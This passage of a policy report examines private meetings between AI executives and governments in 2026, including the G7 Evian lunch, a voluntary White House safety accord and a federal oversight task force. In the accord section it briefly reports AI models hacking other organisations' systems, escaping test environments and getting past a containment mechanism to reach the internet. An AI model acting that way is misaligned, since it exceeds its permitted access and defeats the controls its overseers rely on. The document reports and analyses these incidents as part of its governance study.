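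The series therefore came to include more countries, and its title changed from "safety" in Britain to "action" in France. These figures count only countries and companies, so they cannot show whether unions or independent safety researchers gained or lost influence. They are evidence against the idea that governments steadily restricted access after 2023. The Evian lunch was a separate event with a different purpose.

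### The guests in Evian

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so President Emmanuel Macron controlled the invitations. He personally invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026). Five days before the lunch, Macron's office released a guest list, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google confirmed they would attend (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit*, 2026).

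Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* gives 11 names and calls the list "non-exhaustive". The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports 12 invitations and names Sarvam AI co-founder Vivek Raghavan instead of his fellow co-founder Pratyush Kumar. The Associated Press adds the Italian company Domyn. The table combines these reports.

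| Country | Guests |
|---|---|
| United States | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Alexandr Wang (Meta), Marc Benioff (Salesforce) |
| United Kingdom | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind, which is American-owned), Victor Riparbelli (Synthesia) |
| France | Arthur Mensch (Mistral) |
| Canada | Aidan Gomez (Cohere) |
| Germany | Robin Rombach (Black Forest Labs) |
| Italy | The head of Domyn |
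| Japan | Ren Ito (Sakana AI) |
| India | Vivek Raghavan (Sarvam AI) |

Every G7 country had at least one company at the lunch. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, sees this as deliberate, because the other members did not want to depend entirely on American technology. Hassabis, Mensch and Wang had also attended the Bilderberg Meeting in Washington two months earlier.

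No defence AI firm appears in any of these reports, so the growing overlap between AI and defence executives at Bilderberg did not extend to this lunch. Military business was still represented indirectly, because OpenAI and Google held Pentagon contracts and Mistral was working with Helsing.

The reports also don't mention an independent scientist or a union leader. France may have invited some who declined, but neither Macron's office nor the press has said so. Business groups and unions can send recommendations to the G7 through formal channels, called Business 7 and Labour 7, but in Evian a few companies also got to speak to presidents and prime ministers in person.

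The official theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". That wording presupposes that deployment should be rapid, which some safety researchers would dispute and many unions would want to negotiate.

### What they discussed

The lunch was closed to the press, but guests talked about it freely afterwards. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) draws on accounts from five people who were there and one participant's detailed notes. Axios' *New global order* quotes from the speeches of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

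The meeting lasted a little over two hours. Macron said that the leaders of the G7 and its partner countries took part. With the executives, that made about 26 people, or about five minutes each if they had shared the time equally. President Trump spent some of his time talking about an uncle who had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and about a ceasefire with Iran. The private meetings around the lunch offered a better chance to persuade someone. Altman met privately with many of the leaders, and several executives did so with Macron.

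China came up repeatedly, and the three best-known executives all urged democracies to cooperate on AI. Two made specific proposals. Altman asked for an international forum to set standards for testing AI models and provide impartial analysis of their risks, while Hassabis wanted an American-led standards body.

Mensch told POLITICO that the lunch did not address the previous week's American order against Anthropic "head-on". But Macron told reporters that he had made a forceful plea for American companies to share their most advanced models, according to *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WOKV.

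Some guests had a commercial interest in attending. Before the summit, Chan reports, Gomez's company said it hoped to extend its "sovereign AI" partnerships to every G7 country. Foreign leaders worried about depending on American models were ideal customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and being photographed beside heads of government may have helped them with investors. These interests don't make the executives' advice wrong, and the leaders at least knew whom each guest worked for. The public usually can't learn even that much about the interests of an official at a private retreat.

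### What the G7 published afterwards

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements in Evian, which Macron listed at his closing press conference (G7 Research Group's *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026)). None was about AI as such. One called for safer online services for children, including protective default settings. Another, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), has a paragraph on frontier AI. It asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies, "while considering implications for productivity and labour markets", but does not ask them to consult unions.

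Macron also announced that a group of democracies would build a "platform" to set common standards for the most advanced models, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. This resembles what Altman and Hassabis had just asked for, but that is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. The G7 had already produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the EU was pushing for more cooperation. Hassabis himself said that "everyone's been talking about" a standards body. Macron's description also does not include American leadership, the feature Hassabis wanted most explicitly.

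A plan to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models raises a similar problem. Bitter lists it among the initiatives that reportedly came out of the working session. But Reuters had reported on the idea the day before the lunch, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The lunch may have advanced the plan, but the idea predates it. Diplomatic papers from the preceding days would show how much the executives added to either plan.

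### The UN's alternative

Less than three weeks later, the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to helping countries build their own AI capacity. Most other groups put safety first, a difference that a meeting of governments alone would not have revealed.

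A new 40-member scientific panel also presented its first report. Its co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, who attended Bilderberg in 2024, and the journalist Maria Ressa. They declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The table compares the three meetings. The UN column draws on United Nations' *Featured Attendees (2026)* (2026), which covers prominent guests only.

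| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Evian lunch, 2026 | UN dialogue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the list counts | Organisations | People | Featured guests |
| Frontier developers | 6 | 5 | 1 (Google, including Google DeepMind) |
| Defence AI firms | 2 | None named | None |
| Independent safety voices | At least 7 | None named | Several, including Bengio |
| Labour voices | None | None named | None |

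The absence of union leaders from the UN's featured guests is surprising. The guests included leaders of the International Chamber of Commerce and the United States Council for International Business, which both represent employers. The closest to a workers' representative was Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization, but that body represents governments and employers as well as unions. Union officials may have attended without being listed on the page. Even so, opening a meeting to civil society evidently does not guarantee unions a prominent place.

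The UN also had trouble attracting the people with the most control over AI. Microsoft's president was a featured guest, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral was. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, sent a White House adviser to speak rather than a cabinet member. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some experts found the Geneva talks abstract and noted that the UN has approved only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

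That discussion took place under the Chatham House Rule, and the organisers still published a summary of the arguments, without names.

Another part of the UN system, its telecommunications agency, has moved closer to the Evian model. In July it helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The executives hold continuing seats, unlike the guests at the Evian lunch. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

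### Executives at the leaders' table

Kirton (2026) argues for the lunch in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. He points out that no G7 leader is an expert on AI, and that Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed security weaknesses in their own computer systems. The executives could explain what was coming. They could also tell Trump things he might not accept from a European, such as that America needs its allies to stay ahead of China. Kirton counts the lunch as only the second formal summit session G7 leaders had held with business representatives, after a meeting with internet executives in 2011.

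The leaders had good reason to hear from the developers, since only the developers know what their unreleased models can do, and they would have to carry out much of what the leaders agreed. That is a weaker reason to hear only from companies. Executives have a stake in how leaders understand the risks, and an independent scientist could have challenged their account on the spot. A union leader could have done the same on jobs, which came up in the discussions, according to *Évian 2026* (2026), a paper from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank.

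The same paper describes the executives as "quasi-diplomatic players" and says that such arrangements raise serious questions about legitimacy and representation. Axios goes further, writing that the executives' companies are now "the equivalent of nation-states" and that leaders treated the executives as peers. The seating supports the claim about peers. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Benioff. Altman, Amodei and Wang each took the chair normally reserved for a visiting leader when they were photographed with Macron.

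The second claim is an exaggeration. An American order had just taken Anthropic's best models offline around the world, and no company could take comparable action against the United States. The executives also had no vote on the nine statements. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

Canadian and Italian leaders are in a weaker position because they cannot order OpenAI to keep its models available and depend on decisions by American companies and the American president. European leaders still have some power, since the EU's AI Act already requires developers to test their most capable models and report to regulators. But a prime minister who needs access to a product may find it harder to regulate the company that sells it. This could happen without the lunch, though a friendly private meeting could add the kind of personal influence that Kwak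 describes.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, proposes a compromise in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). (Google and Meta are among the think tank's donors.) He calls the executives' standards proposal "obviously self-serving" but thinks the G7 should accept it on two conditions. Governments and civil society must help write the standards, which should cover competition and company conduct as well as technical matters. Governments must also be able to enforce them. His best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering and which can blacklist countries that ignore its standards.

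Enforcement would address the worry that voluntary standards let companies look accountable while giving up little. But if large developers wrote the rules, enforcement would also make it harder for smaller companies to compete. Mensch warned after the lunch that "owning the standards and enforcing them" is how a company becomes unassailable in foreign markets. He has an interest in saying this because he runs a smaller competitor of the American developers, but his warning fits Stigler's theory. Large developers can afford expensive tests that a new company cannot. Once governments publish a draft standard, outsiders could check for this problem by comparing the draft with what each company asked for and estimating what compliance would cost the smallest participating firms.

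## The White House lunch and accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, three months after the lunch in Evian, President Trump hosted a closed lunch for AI executives. That day, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. By the next day, reporters had traced the text to the head of one of the six companies. Outsiders can rarely follow an idea from a private conversation to a published policy, so this case shows unusually clearly how access can turn into influence.

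### Who accepted and who came

The guest list comes from *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), an Axios report published that morning. Isenstadt and Curi obtained a list of 31 people who had confirmed they would attend. They name 29, and the other two are probably the hosts, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson.

| Group | Confirmed guests |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers (5) | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (SpaceX, which owns xAI) |
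| Defence AI firms (2) | Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar (Palantir) |
| Chipmakers (4) | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Hock Tan (Broadcom), Sanjay Mehrotra (Micron) |
| Other technology companies (5) | Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Jeff Bezos (Amazon), Nikesh Arora (Palo Alto Networks), Bill McDermott (ServiceNow), Brandon Rahbar Daniels (Exiger) |
| Investors (3) | David Sacks (a former White House AI adviser), Brad Gerstner, Chamath Palihapitiya |
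| Officials (10) | JD Vance, Scott Bessent, Howard Lutnick, Susie Wiles, Richard Walters, Will Scharf, Jared Isaacman, Michael Kratsios, Sean Cairncross, Jay Clayton |

The list shows who planned to attend, but there is evidence of attendance for only some of them. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report, places Brockman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Huang at the meeting. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nadella and Bezos also attended. *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Karp spoke to CNBC outside the White House that day, which makes it very likely that he was at the lunch. There is no similar evidence for Sankar.

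Karp told CNBC that "we have to take responsibility for the dangers we're aware of", but Palantir did not sign the accord. The accord's scope partly explains this, because it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models. It is harder to explain why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, since both train large models of their own and were represented at the lunch.

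None of the 29 named guests was a labour representative or an independent safety expert. All 19 from outside government were executives or investors. Seats were limited, but three went to investors. The guest most openly worried about the technology was Amodei, who runs a frontier developer. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were warning that same day that AI could begin to accelerate its own development, were not on the list.

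After the lunch, Trump led Johnson and the executives onto the White House driveway and took reporters' questions for about half an hour. This made the lunch more open than most closed forums in one respect, because reporters could ask about the agreement on the day it was made, although they had not heard the discussion beforehand.

### The four commitments

The fullest account of the text is Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Zuckerberg, Pichai, Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Huang signed for their companies, alongside Trump. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

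1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
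4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking was a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and models from OpenAI and Meta had got out of the companies' closed test environments.

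The signatories also promised to meet regularly to discuss safety standards. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, writes that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. OpenAI, for example, has had a safety committee on its board since 2024. But existing controls had failed in July, when an OpenAI model got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. For companies that already had internal controls, the outside auditor was potentially the most useful addition, because an auditor might find weaknesses that the company's own staff had missed or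 preferred not to report.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements, sets no penalties and gives no agency the job of enforcing it. As signed, it also had no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish them. Companies have a general duty to fix problems, but no specific duty to delay a model that fails an audit.

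A signatory that skipped its audit would therefore break no law, but it could be sued for advertising an audit that never took place. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often sued companies that broke their published privacy promises. A company that hired a friendly auditor and gave it little to examine would be much harder to catch.

The four commitments also do not mention jobs or limit military use, the subjects on which unions and defence firms, respectively, have most at stake. They leave military use unrestricted although the Pentagon and Anthropic had spent much of the year fighting over such limits.

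### A draft that came before the lunch

Zuckerberg circulated a draft of the accord before the lunch, as Gold (2026) first reported in Semafor in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. The idea came from a conversation at the previous week's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson. Zuckerberg and Huang then discussed principles for the next meeting with Trump, and Huang helped gather support among the guests.

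Politico confirmed the account the same day. Its five sources, who knew about the meeting, said Zuckerberg had done more than anyone else to create the accord, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text before the lunch. Stan reports that Meta declined to comment to Politico.

Two news organisations reached the same conclusion, which makes it fairly reliable, but all their sources are anonymous and some may have spoken to both. People close to an agreement can also have reasons to exaggerate or play down one person's part in it. Trump pulled Zuckerberg forward from the group on the driveway to explain the terms, which fits the reports. The reports do not show which phrases came from Meta, Nvidia or the White House, and the officials' contribution could have been anything from a few words to an entire commitment.

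The seating plan at the state dinner was unusually important. Sources described the conversation, a draft followed within days, and the president signed the final version, whereas a shared table usually shows only that two people could have talked. But Johnson already opposed heavy regulation, so the conversation may have given him a way to do what he already wanted without changing his mind.

### Who would certify the auditors

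Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an audit is worth little if the company can choose a lenient auditor. Desai is particularly concerned about firms that certify controls they helped to design, and about reports whose narrow scope leaves out major risks.

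Desai's company sells AI audits, so strict rules on who qualifies could bring it business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a second auditor with the same interest, openly says that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Even so, the history of financial auditing supports their argument well. American accountants largely regulated themselves until Enron collapsed in 2001. The following year Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and barred those auditors from designing the financial systems they would later check.

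Three of the accord's signatories may set the rules for AI auditors. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Later reports said it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

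OpenAI's statement confirms that the project exists. The plan to certify auditors is less certain, because it comes from unnamed sources and the founders could still change it. The project predates the lunch, and the reports do not mention Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX as founders, so it would be wrong to say that the six signatories agreed at the White House to certify their own auditors. But if the reports are right, three companies that have promised to hire independent auditors will also help decide who qualifies as an independent auditor.

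The companies' model is FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI companies' plan has no such membership requirement or government oversight, and its enforcement powers are undecided.

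The companies would have preferred a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In this case, part of the industry asked for more supervision than the government was willing to provide.

### A dinner, a blocked bill and $25 million

Amodei's private dinner with Trump that week, on Sunday 27 September, bears on how the accord came about. Amodei was in an awkward position because an appeals court had that month allowed the Pentagon to go on excluding Anthropic, and he had been the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down AI development. The accord does not address the pace of development, so if he asked Trump for a slowdown, he did not get one. Or they may have talked mainly about Anthropic's own troubles with the government.

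On the day of the lunch, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. The timing is weak evidence that either event caused the other. Trump and Johnson had both argued against heavy regulation for some time, and the bill's opponents may have settled their position long before anyone saw Zuckerberg's draft. Critics can still say that the companies offered a voluntary promise just as a binding requirement was under discussion.

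Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political group aligned with Trump. Reuters found the gifts in federal election records, which show that AI executives and investors were among the group's largest individual donors that year.

The donations went to a campaign group and not to Trump personally, so they create a conflict of interest only if political support counts as private gain. They probably helped Brockman get a hearing, but the accord shows no sign of special treatment for OpenAI. The company accepted the same terms as Anthropic, whose chief executive Trump's supporters often attack. The stronger concern is that donors as a group benefit from an administration that prefers self-regulation. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the administration's policy before and after the donations, taking into account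 Trump's 2023 promise to cancel Biden's AI rules.

Three signatories also helped pay for another event that day, the launch of America.gov, the administration's AI tool for finding government services. The event's programme listed Google, SpaceX, Meta and the investment firm 8VC as sponsors. Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder whose name appeared in Dialog's records, founded 8VC. The amounts are not public, and sponsoring a launch is a small favour compared with $25 million, but officials accepted money from companies on the same day they negotiated with them.

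Public opinion gave both sides a reason to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought that slowing AI development would be good. With congressional elections five weeks away, Trump had a political motive to announce something on AI safety, whatever the executives wanted. The poll preceded the accord, so it cannot show whether the accord reassured anyone, and its published results do not show whom Americans would trust to write the rules.

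### The Super Intelligence Force

At the lunch, Trump talked about appointing about ten people to watch over the industry. A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force followed, and began work in mid-October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehave, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Counted from mid-October, the 120 days would end in February 2027.

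Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. He ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience of supervising an industry that partly regulates itself. He has three vice chairs:

- Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, now helps to oversee that company's safety promises.
- Scott Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in xAI. His financial disclosures would show whether he kept any interest in the firm's funds.
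- Andrew Ferguson became chair of the FTC in 2025. The FTC's power over deceptive claims is the nearest thing the accord has to an enforcement mechanism.

Michael's position is the most difficult. The Pentagon wants AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, while the force is supposed to make sure that suppliers keep the models under control. These aims are compatible as long as the controls concern accidents and hacking. But if an auditor found a model too unreliable for a particular military task, Michael would have a reason to want a different finding.

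The force promised in its charter to consult consumer, public-interest and religious groups. This would include some of the people missing from the lunch, though the promise does not mention unions. Reports of the force's December meeting name only officials and the six companies. The force set its first deadlines with only the companies, though it may have held other meetings or may plan to consult outsiders before its 120 days run out.

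Those deadlines came on 3 December. The table follows the White House statement quoted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team; appoint an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls; try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its promises |

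The dates make the promises easier to check, because by early January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies and the force have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting.

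The timing is also a problem, because companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the body that may certify auditors might not exist until 2027. The first audits could begin before anyone has agreed on what makes a good audit. The risk would be lower if auditors disclosed any commercial ties to a company before starting work and made clear in their reports what they examined, as Desai recommends.

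The task force's legal form also matters because the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover groups made up only of officials, as the case of Cheney's energy group showed. The Act would probably have applied if Trump had appointed ten outsiders to advise him.

### A first step, or companies writing their own rules

The accord's supporters can point to its speed. It was signed about a week after the conversation at the state dinner, and the companies had firm deadlines two months later. By comparison, the Senate's AI Insight Forums had led to no broad AI law almost two years after they began. Because models are already breaking into other organisations' computers, a modest promise now may prevent more harm than a better law in three years.

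Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do, and Amodei also called it "a start". Companies that have already built audit teams and board committees will spend less to comply with a law requiring them, so they may have less reason to oppose one. An agreement among competitors is also useful in itself, because each company can take precautions without fearing that the others will skip them.

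The signatories disagree about what the accord will lead to. Amodei said that the means of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were "still under discussion". By contrast, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Sacks treated the accord as an accomplishment and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees the accord as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

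Past experience gives mixed support to the idea that voluntary commitments are a first step towards binding rules. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which included testing by outside experts. Biden then issued an order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The commitments did lead to a binding rule, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. A law passed by Congress would have been harder to remove.

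Critics object mainly to the companies having written the rules themselves. Companies that do this know which promises will burden them least, and can leave out whatever they would rather not do. A consumer group or an independent safety researcher, if included, would probably have asked for at least a published summary of each audit, and a union might have asked for protection for employees who report that a control has failed. The executives had little reason to raise either. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former senior Meta executive, were among those who had criticised self-regulation in the days before the lunch.

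The objection is weaker against the two companies whose heads, Amodei and Sam Altman, publicly called for greater government oversight in the weeks before the lunch. Altman also told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. A sceptic could answer that companies risk little by asking for regulation when the government is unlikely to agree. Either way, the final text is weaker than what two of the six companies said they wanted, which suggests that the administration or the other signatories kept it from going further.

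### How far the record meets the capture test

Of the three things that Carpenter and Moss require, action by the industry is the best documented here. Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the text, circulated it and found an ally to gather support, and the president signed the result. Allegations of capture seldom have evidence this direct, but it does not establish intent. Zuckerberg may have wanted to prevent legislation, reassure customers, make accidents less likely, or all three. Messages in which Meta's staff discussed the accord as a substitute for legislation would be strong evidence of the first motive.

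A shift in policy away from the public interest is much harder to show, because it depends on what would have happened without the accord. The draft order on federal oversight had already stalled, and both hosts preferred light regulation. If the realistic alternative was no policy, the accord moved policy slightly in the public's favour, even if it also suited the companies. If the alternative was mandatory review, the accord may have helped to prevent it, which would be close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. To support that charge, critics need to show that the Senate bill had a realistic chance of passing, and that some of its opponents rejected it because the companies had made, or were about to make, a voluntary promise.

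The public interest also needs a definition that others can challenge. Carpenter's preferred standard is a law that Congress has passed, but there is no broad federal law on the safety of frontier models. The Reuters/Ipsos poll shows that most Americans were worried, but that doesn't show that a mandatory review would work better than an audit. A sounder standard would compare the two using estimates of the accidents each would prevent and the costs each would impose.

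Drafts of the accord would be the most useful evidence of both the shift and the intent, since they would show what the administration's officials added, removed or failed to ask for. Any copies in the president's files are presidential records, which the public cannot request until five years after Trump leaves office. A FOIA request to Clayton's office or the Commerce Department could produce a copy sooner, if either received one and no exemption applied.

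## What research shows about private access and policy

Documents that would show how a private meeting changed a policy, such as the early drafts of the White House accord, seldom become public. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of access in share prices, visitor logs, comments on proposed rules and registers of officials' meetings, and have interviewed people who see lobbying firsthand. Only the interviews with Bilderberg guests examine a closed forum directly.

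### White House meetings and share prices

The Obama White House published its visitor logs, which let researchers measure what a meeting was worth to a company. In *All the President's Friends* (2020), Brown and Huang searched the logs for top executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares. They found 2,401 meetings with federal officials between 2009 and 2015, and tracked each company's share price from one day before the meeting to ten days after.

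Brown and Huang measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain. If a company's shares normally move in line with the market, but rise by 1.38% over those 12 days while the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is 0.38%. That is the average they found, and it comes to $38 million for a company worth $10 billion. Many shares move by more than 0.38% on an ordinary day, so the method is too imprecise to value any single meeting, but most of the random movements cancel out across 2,401 meetings.

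Shares in companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's gained 0.51%, and shares in the others gained 0.27%. Conversable Economist's *Corporate Benefits from White House Visits* (2017) suggests more innocent reasons for corporate visits to the White House. The White House may want to be associated with successful companies, or may be rewarding loyal supporters with an invitation, but neither reason explains why the companies' shares would rise.

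Executives might also visit just when their companies are about to receive good news anyway. Brown and Huang ran three further tests that bear on this:

- Shares also rose when the White House released the logs, especially for visits the press had not reported. This suggests that investors valued the meeting itself.
- In the three days after Donald Trump's election in 2016, companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.7% worse than similar companies, after allowing for donations, lobbying and government contracts.
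- Companies whose executives had meetings won more government contracts afterwards than matched companies without meetings. They also seem to have received more favourable treatment from regulators.

The election finding has another possible explanation. Obama's officials may have preferred to meet companies that benefited from his policies, and investors may have been reacting to the end of those policies. The contract finding is ambiguous too, because the coming contract may have caused the meeting. An agency that is about to hire a company has a good reason to invite its chief executive in.

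Shareholders can also gain without the public losing. The $10 billion company's value might rise by $38 million because it won a contract with the best product at a fair price, which leaves taxpayers no worse off. It might rise by the same amount because the company took the contract from an equally good competitor, whose shareholders then bear the loss, or because officials dropped a safety rule that would have prevented $100 million worth of accidents.

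Repeating the study for AI would be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately owned when the White House lunch took place in September 2026, so they had no daily share price to measure. Financial Advisor's *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price* reports that Trump closed the visitor logs in April 2017, which made a thorough study of his administration impossible. The guest list for the September lunch did become public, but the companies there had closely related businesses and all visited on the same day. Senators also blocked a bill on mandatory AI reviews that day, so a rise in Meta's or Nvidia's shares could have reflected either event.

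### What policy experts say about the lobbying

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked experts how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts called each channel of influence important.

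| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials, including at private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or work with the researchers who inform policy | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their systems or release only flattering ones | 9 |
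| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists through sponsorship and personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

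Several of these channels could operate at a closed forum. One interviewee described attending "dinners where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition". Another said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO", which matches Kwak's account of how status influences regulators. But no interviewee suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believes financial regulators did with bankers.

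Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy at that point. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. That makes it hard to state the public interest clearly, which Carpenter and Moss require.

Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews and donations in four, but these counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how well it works. The interviewer also showed them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews predate the Senate's roadmap and Trump's return to office, so they describe a different political situation from the one in 2026.

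Expert recollections can also leave out relevant facts. One expert recalled in an interview that Chuck Schumer's top aide went to work for Microsoft, and that Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first Senate AI Insight Forum. But the official guest list also includes two people from Palantir, though one may have been a colleague and not a speaker, so Microsoft's two seats look less like a special favour.

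In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms", including private meetings outside regulated channels. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. In six of the articles, private meetings appeared alongside complaints about red tape.

The study is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as a measure of how common they are. Two people read each of the 100 articles independently. At first they agreed completely on only 21, and they settled the rest by discussion. The results also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search.

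One disagreement was over the partnership between Mistral and Helsing, which an article described as an attempt by Mistral to build stronger ties with the German government. One reader labelled this economic coercion of a government, but the other did not, and the team dropped the label. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They count a private meeting as a capture mechanism whether or not any policy changed, so the 249 instances could include many meetings that had no effect on policy.

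### Evidence in public comments

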